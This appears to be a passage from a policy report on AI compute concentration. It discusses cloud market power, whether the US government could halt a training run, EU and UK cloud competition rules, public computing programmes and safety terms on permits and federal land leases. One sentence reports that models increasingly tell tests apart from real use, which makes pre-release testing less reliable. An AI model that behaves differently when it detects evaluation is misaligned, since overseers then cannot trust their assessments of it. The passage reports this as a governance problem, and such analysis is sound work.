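Marciniak argues that a company's market power can become a form of private government, in which its contracts and technical choices determine who may use an important service and for what. He sees the greatest danger where people depend on the service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and have nowhere to appeal. He does not think a company's size is wrong in itself.

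Marciniak writes that a university without industrial-scale compute can study small models but may be unable to reproduce or challenge a company's claims about a frontier model. Cloud companies offer researchers free credits, but the credits may steer research towards topics that suit the provider's platform and make researchers dependent on companies they ought to evaluate.

Outsiders rely heavily on what developers choose to disclose. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most risk management remains voluntary. They also find that testing before release has become less reliable because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Giving outsiders more compute would not fix this, since developers have plenty and face the same problem.

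Supervision can also concentrate power. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator collecting reports on every large training run would hold secrets that spies and competitors want. Staff who moved from the regulator to a company could take some of that knowledge with them.

A government may also become too close to an indispensable supplier. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 during a security scandal linked to chip sales to China. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied it directly, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump was intervening in the leadership of a company whose exports his administration licenses. Members of both parties in Congress, by contrast, want investigations and stricter controls. A scandal at a smaller company would probably have attracted less attention,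 which gives some support to the view that prominence helps oversight.

### Could a government stop a training run?

If the US government wanted to stop an American developer's training run, or allow it only after safety tests, it could try to act through the lenders, landlords, utilities and suppliers the developer depends on. It has some legal power over most of them, but usually for an unrelated purpose.

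| Whom it could reach | Legal power | What the power is for | Effect on an American developer's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | Export licences | Keeping chips from restricted countries | None if the chips stay in the United States |
| Foreign data centre | The November 2026 rule | Chinese-owned companies' use of chips | None |
| Lender | Bank supervision and sanctions | Unsound lending and foreign threats | Little |
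| Utility | State and federal regulation | Reliability, fair terms and cost | Indirect and slow |
| On-site gas plant | Air permits | Pollution | Could cut the power, but slowly |
| Cloud company or landlord | No general power to stop a customer's run | | None, unless the owner chooses to act |
| The developer itself | Government purchasing | Supply security | Lost sales, but the run continues |

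Lenders offer the government little control over a training run because a developer needs them before the run, not during it. Anthropic's chip lenders had paid for much of the hardware as it arrived. Federal bank supervisors do not oversee many of these lenders, including Apollo's funds and an insurance company. The president can block transactions in a declared emergency, but the main law that allows this requires the threat to come largely from abroad.

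A utility can cut supply in an emergency or when a customer breaks its contract. It normally has to treat similar customers alike, so it could hardly refuse power to one data centre because of the AI model it hosts. FERC objected to PJM's plan for cutting power to some large customers partly because the plan appeared discriminatory.

The lawsuit over the turbines at Colossus 2 shows how slow indirect oversight can be. The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026. By November, the site was the largest AI data centre in the world, and a developer would have had time to finish two 90-day training runs.

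From early 2027, SpaceX will be able to end Anthropic's access to Colossus on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. SpaceX will therefore have a clearer right than the government to interrupt Anthropic's work.

Other governments have more direct powers. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Such an order would affect a developer that wants European customers, but it would not stop that developer from training models in Texas. In China, the state controls much of the electricity system and can instruct companies more freely.

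Under American law as it stands in December 2026, the test favours the critics of concentration. But the advocates of compute governance were mostly describing what a government could do with new laws. If Congress required approval for large training runs, a regulator could enforce the rule through a handful of chip designers and cloud companies instead of having to find thousands of machines. The regulator would do better to regulate developers directly and use suppliers as a check, since Anthropic, for example, could move work to another cloud if the government pressed only one.

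### Competition rules for cloud companies

Competition authorities have concentrated on making it easier to switch cloud providers. In the United States, FTC staff described risks in a report on AI partnerships but imposed no remedy, while Europe is closer to binding rules.

In June 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure are "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's rulebook for dominant platforms. They had not met the Act's usual thresholds for users and revenue, so the Commission relied on their importance to the market, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* puts their shares of the European cloud market at 30% and 25%. TechRadar reported in early December that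 a final decision was expected within weeks.

If the Commission confirms its view, Microsoft and Amazon will have six months to comply with rules on interoperability, customer lock-in and favouring their own products, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* (2026). Amazon says the market is competitive and that another EU law, the Data Act, already covers interoperability.

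Britain has relied on persuasion. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in an earlier investigation that competition in cloud services was "not working well", according to DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA*. Since then, Amazon and Microsoft have agreed to connect their data centres with rivals' and to drop data transfer fees for customers who leave. The CMA wants them to do more and has not ruled out a formal cloud investigation, according to the Indian Express's *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip*. The industry group CCIA criticised the lack of a firm timeline, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*.

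These measures would help ordinary businesses more than frontier developers. Anthropic already runs on several clouds. Its difficulties are a shortage of chips and $276.2 billion of minimum payments, and cheaper data transfers would not solve either. The EU's ban on self-preferencing could matter more if the Commission applied it to scarce accelerators, because a cloud company might then have to justify giving its own researchers the newest chips first.

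### Layers that antitrust cannot reach

Akimitsu argues that competition law is weakest in the most concentrated parts of the AI supply chain. An American merger review can shape the cloud and model markets, but it cannot create a second maker of advanced lithography machines or take control of another country's refineries. Governments compete over these parts of the supply chain with export controls, subsidies and new sources of supply.

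He overstates the point slightly. Antitrust law cannot make memory plentiful, but it can punish foreign companies for what they do in American markets. Samsung and Hynix pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing memory prices and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million.

Subsidies can add suppliers because much of the concentration is man-made. China has only 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the metal. Akimitsu suggests guaranteed purchases or minimum prices, which would protect a new refinery from being undercut by an established rival and so let it borrow. A new memory plant takes more than three years to start production, so similar support for chipmaking would do little for a developer that needs chips in 2027.

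### Public computing

Governments can also reduce the need for private capital by giving researchers computing power. The table compares some public programmes with Epoch AI's hypothetical one-gigawatt site.

| Project | Size | Date and status |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource, US | $2.6 billion over six years, as proposed | Plan published in 2023; pilot began in January 2024 |
| Solstice, US Energy Department | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | Announced in October 2025 |
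| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 Nvidia chips | Opened in July 2025 |
| AI gigafactories, EU | Up to five, with about 100,000 chips each | €20 billion fund announced in February 2025; 76 expressions of interest by that June |
| One private gigawatt site | Up to 720,000 GPUs, for $38 billion | Hypothetical |

All five European gigafactories together would hold fewer chips than the private site could. The proposed American budget averages $0.43 billion a year, about 5% of what the private site costs annually. Chip counts don't account for differences in speed, but these gaps are too large for those differences to matter much.

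Independent scrutiny takes much less compute than competing at the frontier. Isambard-AI has more than twice as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, and it could host dozens of copies of Kimi K3, for which Mozilla recommends at least 64 accelerators. A public laboratory with that much compute can examine the best open-weight models closely. To examine Claude or GPT-6.2 in the same way, it would need the developer's permission or a law requiring access, however many chips it had.

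Subsidies for renting compute are quicker to provide but may strengthen the companies that already own it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a provider that sells two businesses the computing they need to adapt its AI model. In this setting, subsidies helped consumers only when compute was already fairly cheap, and they could also raise the provider's profits. The study does not cover frontier training.

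Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training in a joint public-private project. This would give governments direct control over safety and security, but it would also put the most capable AI under a single organisation, and critics of concentration would have to trust the governments that ran it.

### Safety terms on permits and leases

Officials who grant permission to build have influence over developers when developers most need their help. Texas obtained far more answers about water and power once grid approval depended on them, which suggests that officials could obtain safety information the same way.

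The law makes it difficult for local officials to require AI safety tests as a condition of a permit. Zoning boards and air regulators have authority over land or pollution, and a developer could argue that testing an AI model has nothing to do with either. Since 1987, the Supreme Court has required that when officials demand property from an owner in exchange for a land-use permit, the demand must be connected to the project's effects. A town is also unlikely to have anyone who can judge a safety test, and a developer can choose another town.

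The federal government can set conditions on AI developers more freely when it leases them land. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres on terms that included strong security and an evaluation of the national security implications of models developed there. President Trump revoked the order six months later but kept the offer of federal land. Such terms would bind only developers that wanted the land, and most of the largest sites are on private property.

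What a safety condition can cover also depends on when it applies. A building permit is issued years before anyone knows which models the site will train, so it could require the owner to allow inspections and report large runs, but regulators could not use it to assess a particular model. They could do so under Belfield's proposal to require approval before each training run, which would apply to the developer at any site.
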